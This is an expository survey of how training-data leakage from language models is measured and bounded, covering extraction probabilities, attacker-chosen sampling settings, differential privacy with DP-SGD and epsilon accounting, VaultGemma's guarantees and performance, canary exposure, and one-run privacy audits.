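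The two requirements give different figures for *The Da Vinci Code*. The model showed evidence of having memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 queries, or 18.7% if up to five edits were allowed. A regulator asking what users might see needs the lower figures, while the higher one is more relevant to someone who wants to know what the weights contain.

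### Models that fill in blanks

Multiplying the token probabilities from a single pass gives p_z if the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in blanks in an order that can change from one run to the next, so one pass is not enough. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, average the product over several runs. The formula for n then works as before.

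The number of steps also affects the result. A diffusion model can fill all the blanks at once or a few at a time. When it fills several in the same step, it chooses each token independently of the others. If an email address takes six tokens and the model fills them one by one, each correct token helps it predict the rest. Luo and colleagues prove that using smaller steps cannot reduce the chance of an exact match if the order stays the same. Their proof assumes that extra correct context never makes the true token less likely, which their experiments supported. Researchers who report a leakage figure for a diffusion model should therefore state how many steps it used.

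Diffusion models leaked substantially less PII than conventional models in tests that gave them only the preceding text. This agrees with Wang and Asokan's results, but it doesn't make diffusion models safe for redacted documents, where the attacker also has the text after the gap.

### Attackers who choose the settings

Liu and colleagues object that (n, p)-discoverable extraction fixes one sampling scheme, while many commercial interfaces let users change the settings. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on about 900,000 overlapping passages of web text. With k fixed at 40, the share of extractable passages levelled off at around 1.5%, even with 100,000 queries, because top-k sampling made it impossible for the model to generate the others.

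Their alternative uses the rank of each true token. In the earlier example, the model gave the last three digits of Marta's number, "417", a probability of 30%, behind "552" at 60%. An attacker who sets k to 2 raises the chance of "417" to a third. Raising the temperature as well makes the two options almost equally likely, so the chance approaches one half. It can't go higher, because "552" always remains at least as likely. In general, if the true token has rank r, no choice of k and temperature can give it a probability above 1/r. For a whole suffix, the limit is the product

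(1/r₁) × (1/r₂) × … × (1/rₘ).

For the Pythia 12B passage with a 16.2% chance under top-k sampling, 49 of the 50 tokens ranked first and one ranked second, so the limit is 50%. To reach it, an attacker would have to use greedy sampling for most of the passage and change the settings at exactly the right token. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't know which token that is. Their limit is a worst case for a given prompt, while p_z is the chance that an ordinary user with particular settings gets the passage.

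Liu and colleagues turn this limit into a standard called (l, b)-inextractability. An interface meets it if extracting any protected sequence of at least l tokens takes 2ᵇ or more queries on average. That is about a thousand queries if b is 10 and about four billion if b is 32. The sequence that is easiest to extract determines b for the whole collection, which protects people whose data is unusually exposed, since a good average can't hide them. But a single sequence that greedy sampling reproduces brings b down to zero, however safe the others are, so in their experiments they report the share of sequences that fall short of a given level.

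The standard also limits the chance of success for an attacker who doesn't care whose data comes out. If there are M protected sequences and each has at most a 2⁻ᵇ chance of appearing in one query, the chance that at least one appears is at most M × 2⁻ᵇ. With a million sequences and b at 30, this limit is just under one in 1,000, although the chance for any particular sequence is less than one in a billion.

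To test possible defences, Liu and colleagues simulated an interface with open models rather than attacking commercial services. They measured the share of text from a collection of books that an attacker could extract within about four billion queries. It was 20% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.4% for a version trained for chat and further trained against copying. When the simulated interface also restricted access to token probabilities, the share fell to 0.03%.

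The 0.03% is an estimate of what attackers would achieve, not an upper limit. For tokens whose probabilities the interface hides, the method replaces the strict limit of 1/r with the model's ordinary probability. An attacker who can still change k and the temperature might do better than that, even without seeing the probabilities.

### What the tester must know and decide

All these calculations start from a particular prompt, usually the text that precedes the secret in the training data. A developer can look this text up, but an outside tester may have to guess it. If the model has a 2% chance of producing Marta's number after the exact words of the email, her risk from someone who doesn't know those words also depends on what that person types instead.

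In one experiment, the true prefix worked almost as well as the best prompt an attacker could find by automated search. Liu and colleagues optimised prompts for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails, and barely improved on the original 50 tokens despite using hundreds of times more queries. But Nasr and colleagues found that unrelated prompts can bring out passages that the true prefix misses, so it doesn't give an upper limit on what an attacker can extract.

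The tester also needs token probabilities, which are available to developers and to anyone who has downloaded the weights. An outsider testing GPT-5 or Claude through the interfaces that Liu and colleagues examined would have to sample outputs and count how often the string appears. An interface that returns the 20 most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities, helps only if each token of the string is among them.

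Most of the evidence comes from models that only continue a text and may not reflect what chatbot users see. ChatGPT rarely completed memorised passages when given their beginnings, so the p_z calculated for such a prompt could be low even though another prompt would make the model produce the text.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the short strings that matter most for privacy. Hayes and colleagues tested PII only briefly, using phone numbers that appeared several times in the training data of Pythia 2.8B. Top-k sampling with repeated queries extracted more of them than greedy sampling did, and the gap was larger for phone numbers that appeared more often. Extraction rates for 50-token passages can't be used to estimate rates for phone numbers, which may take only a few tokens. With fewer probabilities to multiply, the product can be much higher, whether or not the model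 has memorized the number.

Finally, someone has to choose n and p. Hayes and colleagues recommend no values, because a chance that is acceptable for a common phrase may be unacceptable for a home address. They suggest setting n above the number of queries an attacker could make, which a company could limit with rate limits. The choice of p matters just as much. With 100 queries, Marta's number has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, so it counts as extractable if p is 50% but not if p is 90%. If the tester also publishes the 2% chance per query, readers can apply their own values of n and p.

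## Proving an upper limit with differential privacy

Results from attacks go out of date when someone finds a better attack. ChatGPT emitted training text about 150 times as often once Nasr and colleagues had found the right kind of input. A probability calculated from token scores also applies to only one prompt, and another prompt may make the same text more likely. Differential privacy avoids this problem because the developer proves a property of the training process instead of testing the finished model. The proof holds against every attacker, whatever they know and whatever method they use, including methods not yet invented.

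Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, emphasizes robustness to post-processing, which means that nothing done with a model can weaken the guarantee without going back to the private data. The guarantee therefore covers new prompts, different sampling settings and changes to the model's internal calculations. This matters most for downloadable weights, which a developer can't recall. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that a developer could instead leave a safety margin by testing the weights against unrealistically well-informed attackers, but that margin may not cover a better attack. A differential privacy proof covers better attacks as long as the developer has implemented the training correctly.

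### What epsilon and delta limit

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two collections of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra unit, such as the email with Marta Quill's phone number. Let M(D) be the model that training produces from D. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

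P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and if the same is true with D and D′ exchanged. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the email can make no difference at all, and neither can any other email, so the model learns nothing.

The set S can be any outcome, including "this attacker obtains Marta's number within 100 queries". The definition therefore limits a leakage probability directly:

leakage probability ≤ e^ε × baseline probability + δ.

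The baseline is the chance that the same attack would succeed against a model trained without her email. Suppose the attacker knows all but the last three digits and makes one guess, so the baseline is 1 in 1,000. Ignoring δ, the limit on the attacker's chance of success is 0.27% at ε = 1 and 0.74% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

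Differential privacy limits only what the email adds to the baseline. If the model also trained on a web page that lists Marta's number, the baseline may already be close to 100%. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the proof by Liu and colleagues that hiding a record's presence does not, in general, stop a model from emitting the record's text. A model can produce predictable text without having trained on that particular record.

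Delta allows for outcomes that the factor e^ε doesn't cover. A procedure that published each email with probability δ, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million emails and a δ of one in a million, it would publish one email on average. Developers therefore usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

The parameter δ is not the probability that the guarantee fails, as Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. In their example, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee answered "no" in a staff survey, and then sees a noisy count of the answers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the manager's estimate must stay between about 48% and 52%. If δ is one in ten million, Kazan and colleagues can prove only that the estimate stays in that range with a probability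 of at least 99%, rather than the 99.99999% that would follow if δ were the probability of failure.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, the program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of small changes to the weights that would make the model predict that example better. It then averages the gradients, adjusts the weights and moves on to another batch. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so change the weights a lot, making the model more likely to reproduce it.

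The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), starts by limiting that pull. The program measures the length of each example's gradient g and shrinks it if it exceeds a chosen limit C:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / length of g).

If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its size, while a gradient of length 0.4 stays the same. Adding or removing one example can now change the sum of the gradients by at most C.

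The program then adds random noise to every number in that sum. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier. With an expected batch size of B, the weights change in proportion to

(sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B.

If 10,000 examples in the batch push the weights in the same direction, their combined effect can reach 10,000 times C and easily stands out from the noise. Marta's email contributes at most C, which is about the size of the noise. The model can therefore learn how business emails usually end without learning her number.

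The batches must also be random. In the usual scheme, each example has the same small probability of entering each batch, independently of the others. Most batches don't contain Marta's email, and an attacker can't tell which ones do, so each step reveals less than it would with noise alone.

The noise is the same size however many examples are in the batch, so developers use very large batches to reduce its relative effect. In Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, a model described below, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training with the same computing budget.

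### Adding up the loss over many steps

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one may reveal a little more about the data. The simplest way to bound the total leakage is to add up the ε and δ of every step. For 10,000 steps with an ε of 0.01 each, this gives a total ε of 100, which is too large to be a useful limit.

The true total is much smaller because the steps rarely all point the same way. The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of how many times as likely the result is with Marta's email as without it. Some results suggest her email was there and others suggest it wasn't, so the losses partly cancel. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) calculates this for two noisy yes-or-no answers, each with the same ε. The total loss is 2ε only if both answers point to the truth, which happens 53% of the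 time at ε = 1. The losses cancel completely 39% of the time, and both answers point to the wrong conclusion 7% of the time.

A rule called advanced composition makes use of this cancellation. For k steps with the same ε, and with a small extra allowance δ′ added to δ, the total is

k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + √(2 × k × ε² × ln(1/δ′)).

For 10,000 steps at 0.01 and a δ′ of one in 100,000, this comes to 5.8 instead of 100.

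Programs called accountants do better still, because they use the exact kind of noise and sampling in DP-SGD. The moments accountant, introduced with DP-SGD in 2016, tracks several averages of the privacy loss, called moments, that give extra weight to large losses. Rényi differential privacy, from 2017, turned this idea into a general definition. A Rényi accountant calculates a limit for each of several settings of a number α, adds up the limits over all the steps, and converts each total R into an ordinary epsilon:

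ε = R + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1).

The accountant then reports the lowest result. The conversion loses some precision. Newer numerical accountants avoid this by computing the whole probability distribution of the total privacy loss, which gives the ε for any δ.

A developer who re-analyses an old training run with a better accountant can correctly report a lower ε for the same weights. But a developer who has fixed ε in advance can use the better accountant to justify adding less noise, which makes the model more accurate but easier to attack. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) showed this for classifiers. Two models with the same ε can therefore differ in how well they resist real attacks if their developers used different accountants.

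### From epsilon to odds

Epsilon is easier to understand as a limit on how far an attacker's odds can rise. If δ is zero, the odds that a record was in the training data can rise by a factor of e^ε at most. An attacker who starts with a probability p can end with no more than

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^−ε).

This holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the training data. The table gives the highest probability the attacker can reach.

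| Epsilon | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 2.2% |

An ε of 8 offers almost no proven protection against someone who already has a reasonable suspicion, but it still restricts someone who is guessing blindly. The limit on leakage works the same way. An attacker who has to guess six digits of Marta's number has at most a 0.3% chance of succeeding with one guess. With 100 different guesses, the baseline rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the limit rises to about 30%.

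Odds also help people decide whether to share their data. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) surveyed 963 people about a scenario much like the staff survey above. Some read how many out of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had given a particular answer, first if they didn't take part and then if they did. Others saw five sample reports for each choice. The people given odds understood the risk better but didn't feel they understood it better, which suggests that an organisation shouldn't judge an explanation by asking people whether it was clear. People who were told about ε were more willing to share their data than people given a standard explanation without it, and less willing when the protection was weaker.

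An organisation can also choose ε by deciding how large a rise in an attacker's odds it would accept. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) describes a method in which the organisation sets a limit for each of several attackers with different amounts of prior knowledge. It might accept a tenfold rise for an attacker whose beliefs started far from the truth, but only a doubling for one with no particular expectation. The strictest limit determines ε. The method assumes that δ is zero, so it doesn't apply directly to DP-SGD.

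### One bound for several kinds of attack

A single pair of ε and δ can greatly overstate the privacy risk of private training. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from image classification. The published pair alone implies that a membership attack with a false positive rate of 10% could detect at most 99.95% of training records. A full analysis of the same training run lowers this limit to 61%.

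The pairs are also hard to compare. An ε of 8 with a δ of one in a billion can mean better protection in every respect than an ε of 6 with a δ of one in 100,000. Gomez and colleagues prefer to report a single number, μ. A guarantee of μ means that detecting a record is no easier than telling whether a single random draw came from a normal distribution centred on zero or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. They found that μ summarises the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD almost perfectly.

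The full analysis produces a curve, f, which gives the lowest false negative rate that any membership attack can achieve at each false positive rate. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use it to limit three other kinds of attack at once. These are singling out a person's record, inferring a missing detail such as a diagnosis, and reconstructing a whole record. For each of them,

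chance of success ≤ 1 − f(baseline probability).

This is because a good reconstruction attack can also be used as a good membership attack. Suppose an attacker tries to reconstruct Marta's record and, if the attempt succeeds, concludes that the record was in the training data. If it wasn't, the attempt succeeds at the baseline rate, which is therefore the false positive rate. If it was, the success rate is the true positive rate, which can't exceed 1 − f. In the image example, an attacker with a 10% chance of guessing a secret could therefore raise that chance to at most 61%.

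Kulynych and colleagues applied the formula to the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with an ε of 10.6. A standard analysis allows an attacker's chance of inferring a detail to rise by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case. An analysis based on Rényi differential privacy reduces this to 73 points, and their formula reduces it to 52. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the rise is less than 0.001 points.

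They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify short texts as positive or negative, and allowed the chance of reconstructing a record to rise by no more than 15 percentage points. With the Rényi analysis, they had to add so much noise that the model was right only 52% of the time, barely better than random guessing. With their own analysis, they could add about 20% less noise at the same level of risk, which raised accuracy to 70%.

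Kulynych and colleagues warn that the formula can be abused. A company could assume an attacker who knows unrealistically little, which would give a low baseline and a reassuringly low limit. A regulator who receives such a limit should ask how the baseline was chosen.

### VaultGemma

The best-known language model with such a guarantee for all its training is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. It has a billion parameters and downloadable weights. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2 (VaultGemma Team, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. Google has also published the software it used for clipping, noise and accounting, so others can inspect it (Google Research, *Differentially private machine learning at scale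 with JAX-Privacy*).

The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. This δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences, rather than well below it, because 13 trillion tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences. With a δ of that size, the definition alone would permit a procedure that published about one sequence in full, although the normally distributed noise in DP-SGD doesn't fail in that way.

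The team ran the discoverable extraction test on about a million samples from the training data and found no exact or near copies. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text in this test.

The protection greatly reduced performance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of school science (ARC-E), the ability to choose a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

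| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google says privately trained models are now comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap between private and ordinary models is widest in general knowledge, which would be expected if private models have trouble learning facts that appear only a few times in the training data. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the reference articles were written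 after its release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

VaultGemma appears to have had no successor. Ramesh and colleagues were still using it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

An option that takes less compute is to use DP-SGD only to fine-tune an ordinary model. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for a model that completes code. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. The VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may already have memorised personal data in pretraining.

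Private fine-tuning also makes new facts harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on Wikipedia articles about recent AI products. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims it then wrote were correct. At an ε of 8, 31.6% were correct, which was no better than before fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and invented facts, the model learned none of the facts at an ε of 13 or less, even when one appeared 900 times during training. A company may therefore have to choose between teaching a model the contents of its documents and having a strong privacy guarantee.

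### What the guarantee protects

VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to one sequence, not one person. Sinha and McKenna explain that a model with this guarantee responds almost as if it had never seen a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but that it can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain it.

Under this definition, the protection weakens quickly as more sequences contain Marta's number. Removing one such sequence changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², apart from δ. Removing a second can change it by e² again, so for k sequences the factor is at most e^(2k), as if ε were 2k. The table shows the resulting limits on the chance that an attacker obtains her number.

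| Sequences with her number | Epsilon for all of them together | Baseline of one in a million | Baseline of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0007% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% | no useful limit |
| 7 | 14 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

These figures are worst cases, and an analysis of VaultGemma's actual training might give lower ones. But even people who aren't famous can appear in several sequences. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. The software also split long documents, so a court judgment of 20,000 tokens would fill about 20 sequences and might name the defendant in all of them. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation, so the guarantee is weakest for many of the people most at risk.

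The obvious remedy is to treat everything from one person as a single unit. Sinha and McKenna recommend this when data is clearly linked to users, as messages typed on a phone may be. It is much harder for web text, because information about one person appears in different forms in documents by many authors. Even in a company's email archive, grouping messages by sender would not fully protect Marta, because her colleagues' replies quote her signature.

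A guarantee can also apply separately to a person's data from each period, such as a day. Cyffers recalls that Apple's first use of differential privacy allowed an ε of 16 per person per day. Adding the daily values gives 80 after five days. A regulator therefore learns very little from an ε stated without its unit.

### The dispute over large epsilons

Many developers use values of ε far above 1, because a higher ε means less noise and a more useful model. Researchers disagree about whether such models should still be called private. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), a guide by Google researchers treats an ε of up to 1 as a strong guarantee and an ε of up to 10 as a practical compromise.

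Critics reply that the mathematics no longer supports the claim at such values. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) observes that there is no satisfactory way to interpret an ε of 10 or more. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that any remaining protection comes from the noise, and that developers have to measure that protection afterwards. Many don't, and some have used values above 50 while still describing their data as protected by differential privacy. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) raises the same concern about the label, and quotes the inventors of differential privacy as saying that reasoning about its meaning "becomes unsound when ε is large".

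Defenders answer that the worst case is very unlikely. The definition assumes an attacker who knows all the training data except one unit, and nobody outside Google knows the 13 trillion tokens in VaultGemma's training data. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy et al., 2024) proves tighter limits for attackers who are unsure about the rest of the data. These limits help explain why known attacks often fail against models with a large ε.

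Cyffers adds that the meaning of a given ε depends on how many answers are possible. In a classic survey method, people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with 75% probability and falsely otherwise. This method has an ε of only 1.1, and people have long accepted it as protection. If they chose among 3,790 emoji and gave the true one with the same probability, ε would be about 9.3.

The emoji example shows that a large ε can leave some doubt about the true answer, but it also supports the critics' case. Someone guessing at random would pick the right emoji about once in 3,800 attempts, while someone who saw the reported answer would be right three times in four. Few people would consider a secret such as Marta's phone number protected at those odds.

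Cyffers's stronger argument is that a company that rejects differential privacy because it can't decide on an ε may choose something worse, since many alternatives come with no guarantee at all. Cyffers also accepts that a company using a high ε should not claim full privacy, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

Some of the experimental evidence on large epsilons comes from tabular data rather than language models. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) tested six private programs that generate artificial tables from real ones, with ε between 0.1 and 1,000. As ε rose to about 10, attackers could reconstruct more of people's hidden details. Above 10, the attackers' score rose by about 3.5 points at most. The researchers attribute this levelling off to the programs, which could represent only a limited amount of structure in the data. A language model with billions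 of parameters can store whole passages, so its leakage may not level off in the same way.

The proven limit can be close to 100%, as it is at an ε of 8 for a diagnosis that a neighbour already suspects. The developer then loses the main advantage of a proof and has to rely on tests again. In 2026, Brännvall and colleagues knew of no data protection authority that had set a value for ε.

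## Planting artificial secrets and testing for them

It is hard to measure leakage with real personal data. Marta Quill's phone number may appear in the training data more times than the tester has counted, and a model might guess part of it from her colleagues' numbers. A canary is an artificial secret that the tester adds to the training data. It avoids both problems because the tester decides how many times to insert it, and knows how hard it is to guess because a computer picked it at random.

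A company could invent 1,000 employees, write each an email signature with a random phone number, and add a randomly chosen half of the signatures to the training data. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the inserted numbers than to the others, training on them must be the cause, because the two halves differ only by chance. The company can also insert some signatures once and others ten times to measure the effect of repetition.

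Wei and colleagues used this design for pretraining. They randomly chose how many times to insert each of their biographies and other texts, from 0 to 256. They also removed web documents that already matched these texts, and trained a matching version of each main model without the insertions. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller training collection, and it didn't make the models worse at general tasks.

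### How exposure works

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the usual way of scoring canaries. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills it in at random and inserts the sentence into the training data. After training, the tester sorts all the strings that fit the format by how likely the model finds them. The canary's rank is its place in this list. If R is the number of possible strings,

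exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank.

The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list of candidates from the top. A nine-digit secret has a billion candidates.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit |

The test must compare the planted secret with similar strings because a string's probability depends heavily on how ordinary it is. A model may assign a higher probability to a common phrase than to a strange one, even if only the strange one was in its training data.

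Exposure can't be compared across formats without care. A four-digit PIN has a maximum exposure of 13.3 bits, so an attacker would find a PIN with 13 bits of exposure almost immediately. A 16-digit card number with the same exposure would still have more than a trillion candidates ranked ahead of it.

Scoring a billion strings takes a long time, so testers usually score a random sample and estimate the rank. If no string in the sample scores better than the canary, they can fit a smooth curve to the scores and extrapolate. This estimate can exceed the true maximum, which is why some published figures for nine-digit canaries are above 29.9.

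### The first experiments and Smart Compose

Carlini and colleagues began with a small neural network of a type that predates today's language models. They added a nine-digit canary to five megabytes of financial news, and after training, the network ranked the canary first out of a billion candidates. The network was too small to store all the articles, so it had not copied everything. It had not trained for too long either. In a related test, exposure rose while the network was still getting better at predicting new text and stopped rising when that improvement stopped. Standard techniques for preventing overfitting made no difference.

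The researchers also tested whether an attacker could recover secrets with high exposure. They wrote a search program that extends the most promising partial strings first. With nine-digit canaries, it always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. They then trained networks on individual Enron employees' emails and recovered three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers in them. One was a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits. They did not recover a credit card number with an exposure of 36 bits, because there are ten million times as many possible 16-digit numbers as nine-digit ones.

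Google used the method to test Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users, so it might have suggested one person's secret to another. The testers inserted canaries of five or seven random words, each between 1 and 10,000 times, and trained the model on about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 insertions raised it to only about 10 bits, too little for the search program to recover the words. The model had only millions of parameters, so this result can't be applied to current models, which have thousands of times as many.

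### What exposure leaves out

Exposure doesn't measure the probability that a user will see the secret. The nine-digit canary had the highest possible rank, but the model's score for it corresponds to a probability of only about one in 25,000. The most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2, so greedy sampling would have got the first digit wrong. An ordinary user almost certainly wouldn't have found the number, though someone who could read the probabilities and search systematically would have.

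Exposure also doesn't measure how much more likely the canary is than other strings. An exposure of 10 bits means that the canary is in the top thousandth of the list, not that it is 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase, as Carlini and colleagues describe it. In the nine-digit example, the canary was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Its exposure would have been the same if it had been only 1% more likely than the runner-up.

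A tester must measure a leakage probability directly, by generating outputs or multiplying token probabilities. Canaries still help, because canaries that were never inserted provide a baseline. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) ran the greedy extraction test, with 50-token prefixes and ten-token suffixes, on 3,000 inserted canaries and 3,000 of the same kind that were not inserted. They then subtracted the number of successes among the canaries that were not inserted from the number among those that were.

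### From exposure to epsilon

One canary can rank highly by luck, so testers insert many and report an average. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) calculates that if a model has memorised nothing, the mean exposure would be about 1.44 bits and the median 1 bit, with a quarter of the canaries scoring above 2 bits. A mean of 1.4 bits is therefore not evidence of memorisation. Jagielski prefers the median because a few extreme canaries can distort the mean.

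The median exposure also gives a lower bound on epsilon, which limits how much one record can change the result of training. Suppose a tester has canaries and reference strings, which were drawn in the same way but never inserted. An attacker guesses that a string was in the training data if the model assigns it a higher probability than the median canary. By the definition of a median, this attack detects half the canaries, so its true positive rate is 1/2. Its false positive rate is the share of reference strings with a higher probability than the median canary, which is about 2⁻ᵐ if the median exposure is m.

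If δ is zero, differential privacy requires the true positive rate to be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. Therefore

e^ε ≥ (1/2) / 2⁻ᵐ = 2^(m − 1),

and taking logarithms gives

ε ≥ ln 2 × (m − 1).

A median of 1 gives a bound of zero, which is correct for random guessing, and a median of 10 gives a bound of 6.2. If the tester inserted ten copies of each canary, the 6.2 applies to all ten together, and the bound for a single copy is 0.62.

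These figures are estimates until the tester corrects them for sampling error. With 1,024 reference strings, a median exposure of 10 bits means that none of them ranked above the median canary. A larger set might have included some that did, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. That alone would lower the bound from 6.2 to about 5.1, and sampling error in the canaries could lower it further. With this many reference strings, exposure also can't exceed 10 bits, however thoroughly the model has memorised the canaries. The calculation also treats the canaries as independent, although the same model was trained on all of them.

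### Auditing a single training run

A privacy audit estimates the lowest ε consistent with the evidence. The most direct method is to train a model hundreds of times with a canary and hundreds of times without it, which is far too expensive for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that using many canaries in one run can work almost as well, and their proof doesn't assume that the canaries' scores are independent.

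The tester flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, and trains the model once. The tester then uses the model's scores to guess how each coin landed, skipping the canaries that are hard to call. If δ is zero, the chance that a guess is right is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4.

Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. A true success rate of 90% would correspond to an ε of 2.2, but the tester may have been lucky, so at 95% confidence the result shows only that ε is at least 1.6. A differential privacy proof gives an upper bound on ε. If the lower bound from the test is above that upper bound, there is probably a mistake in the proof or the software.

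Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding canaries to the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. The drawback is that this model also trains on the artificial text. In their main experiments, ten copies of each of the 3,000 canaries replaced 6.4% of the training emails, though they say a company could use fewer.

### The gap between floor and ceiling

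Early audits of language models detected very little leakage. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the random-token canaries used in Google's reports on its PaLM 2 and Gemini models understated the leakage. They tried canaries made from rare tokens, from pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, and from new tokens that they added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else.

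After ordinary fine-tuning of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a membership attack with a false positive rate of 1% detected 49.6% of the canaries with new tokens and 4.2% of those with random tokens. The result was reversed for Llama-3.2-1B, where the attack detected 28.2% of the canaries with new tokens and 44.2% of those with random tokens.

Panda and colleagues then audited the smallest GPT-2 model after fine-tuning it with a proven ε of 4. The table compares their results with those of Steinke and colleagues for an image classifier. All the floors are at 95% confidence.

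| Model and canaries | Proven ceiling | Audited floor |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with access to every training step | 4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-2, random tokens, average of four set-ups | 4 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, new tokens, average of four set-ups | 4 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2, best result for any canary | 4 | 1.29 |

The gap matters because an attacker's guesses could be far more reliable at an ε of 4 than at an ε of 1. A regulator can't tell from an audited lower bound of 1 which value is closer to the truth.

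Part of the gap comes from the size of the test. Panda and colleagues made 100 guesses per audit. Even if all of them had been right, the floor would have been only 2.99 at 99% confidence, too low to confirm the ceiling of 4. They also trained on each canary about 100 times. When they cut this to about once, they could no longer show any leakage, which is a serious limitation for auditing models that see most of their training data only a few times.

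The floor that an audit finds also depends on the attacker's access to the model. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who can see every step of training, while most auditors see only the finished model. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for a ceiling of 4, the best earlier floors were about 1.3 without access to the training steps and 2.2 with it. According to Steinke and colleagues, earlier researchers found floors close to the ceiling when they gave the attacker all the powers that the proof assumes. The ceiling is therefore nearly accurate for that attacker, although it may be far too high for one who can only send queries.

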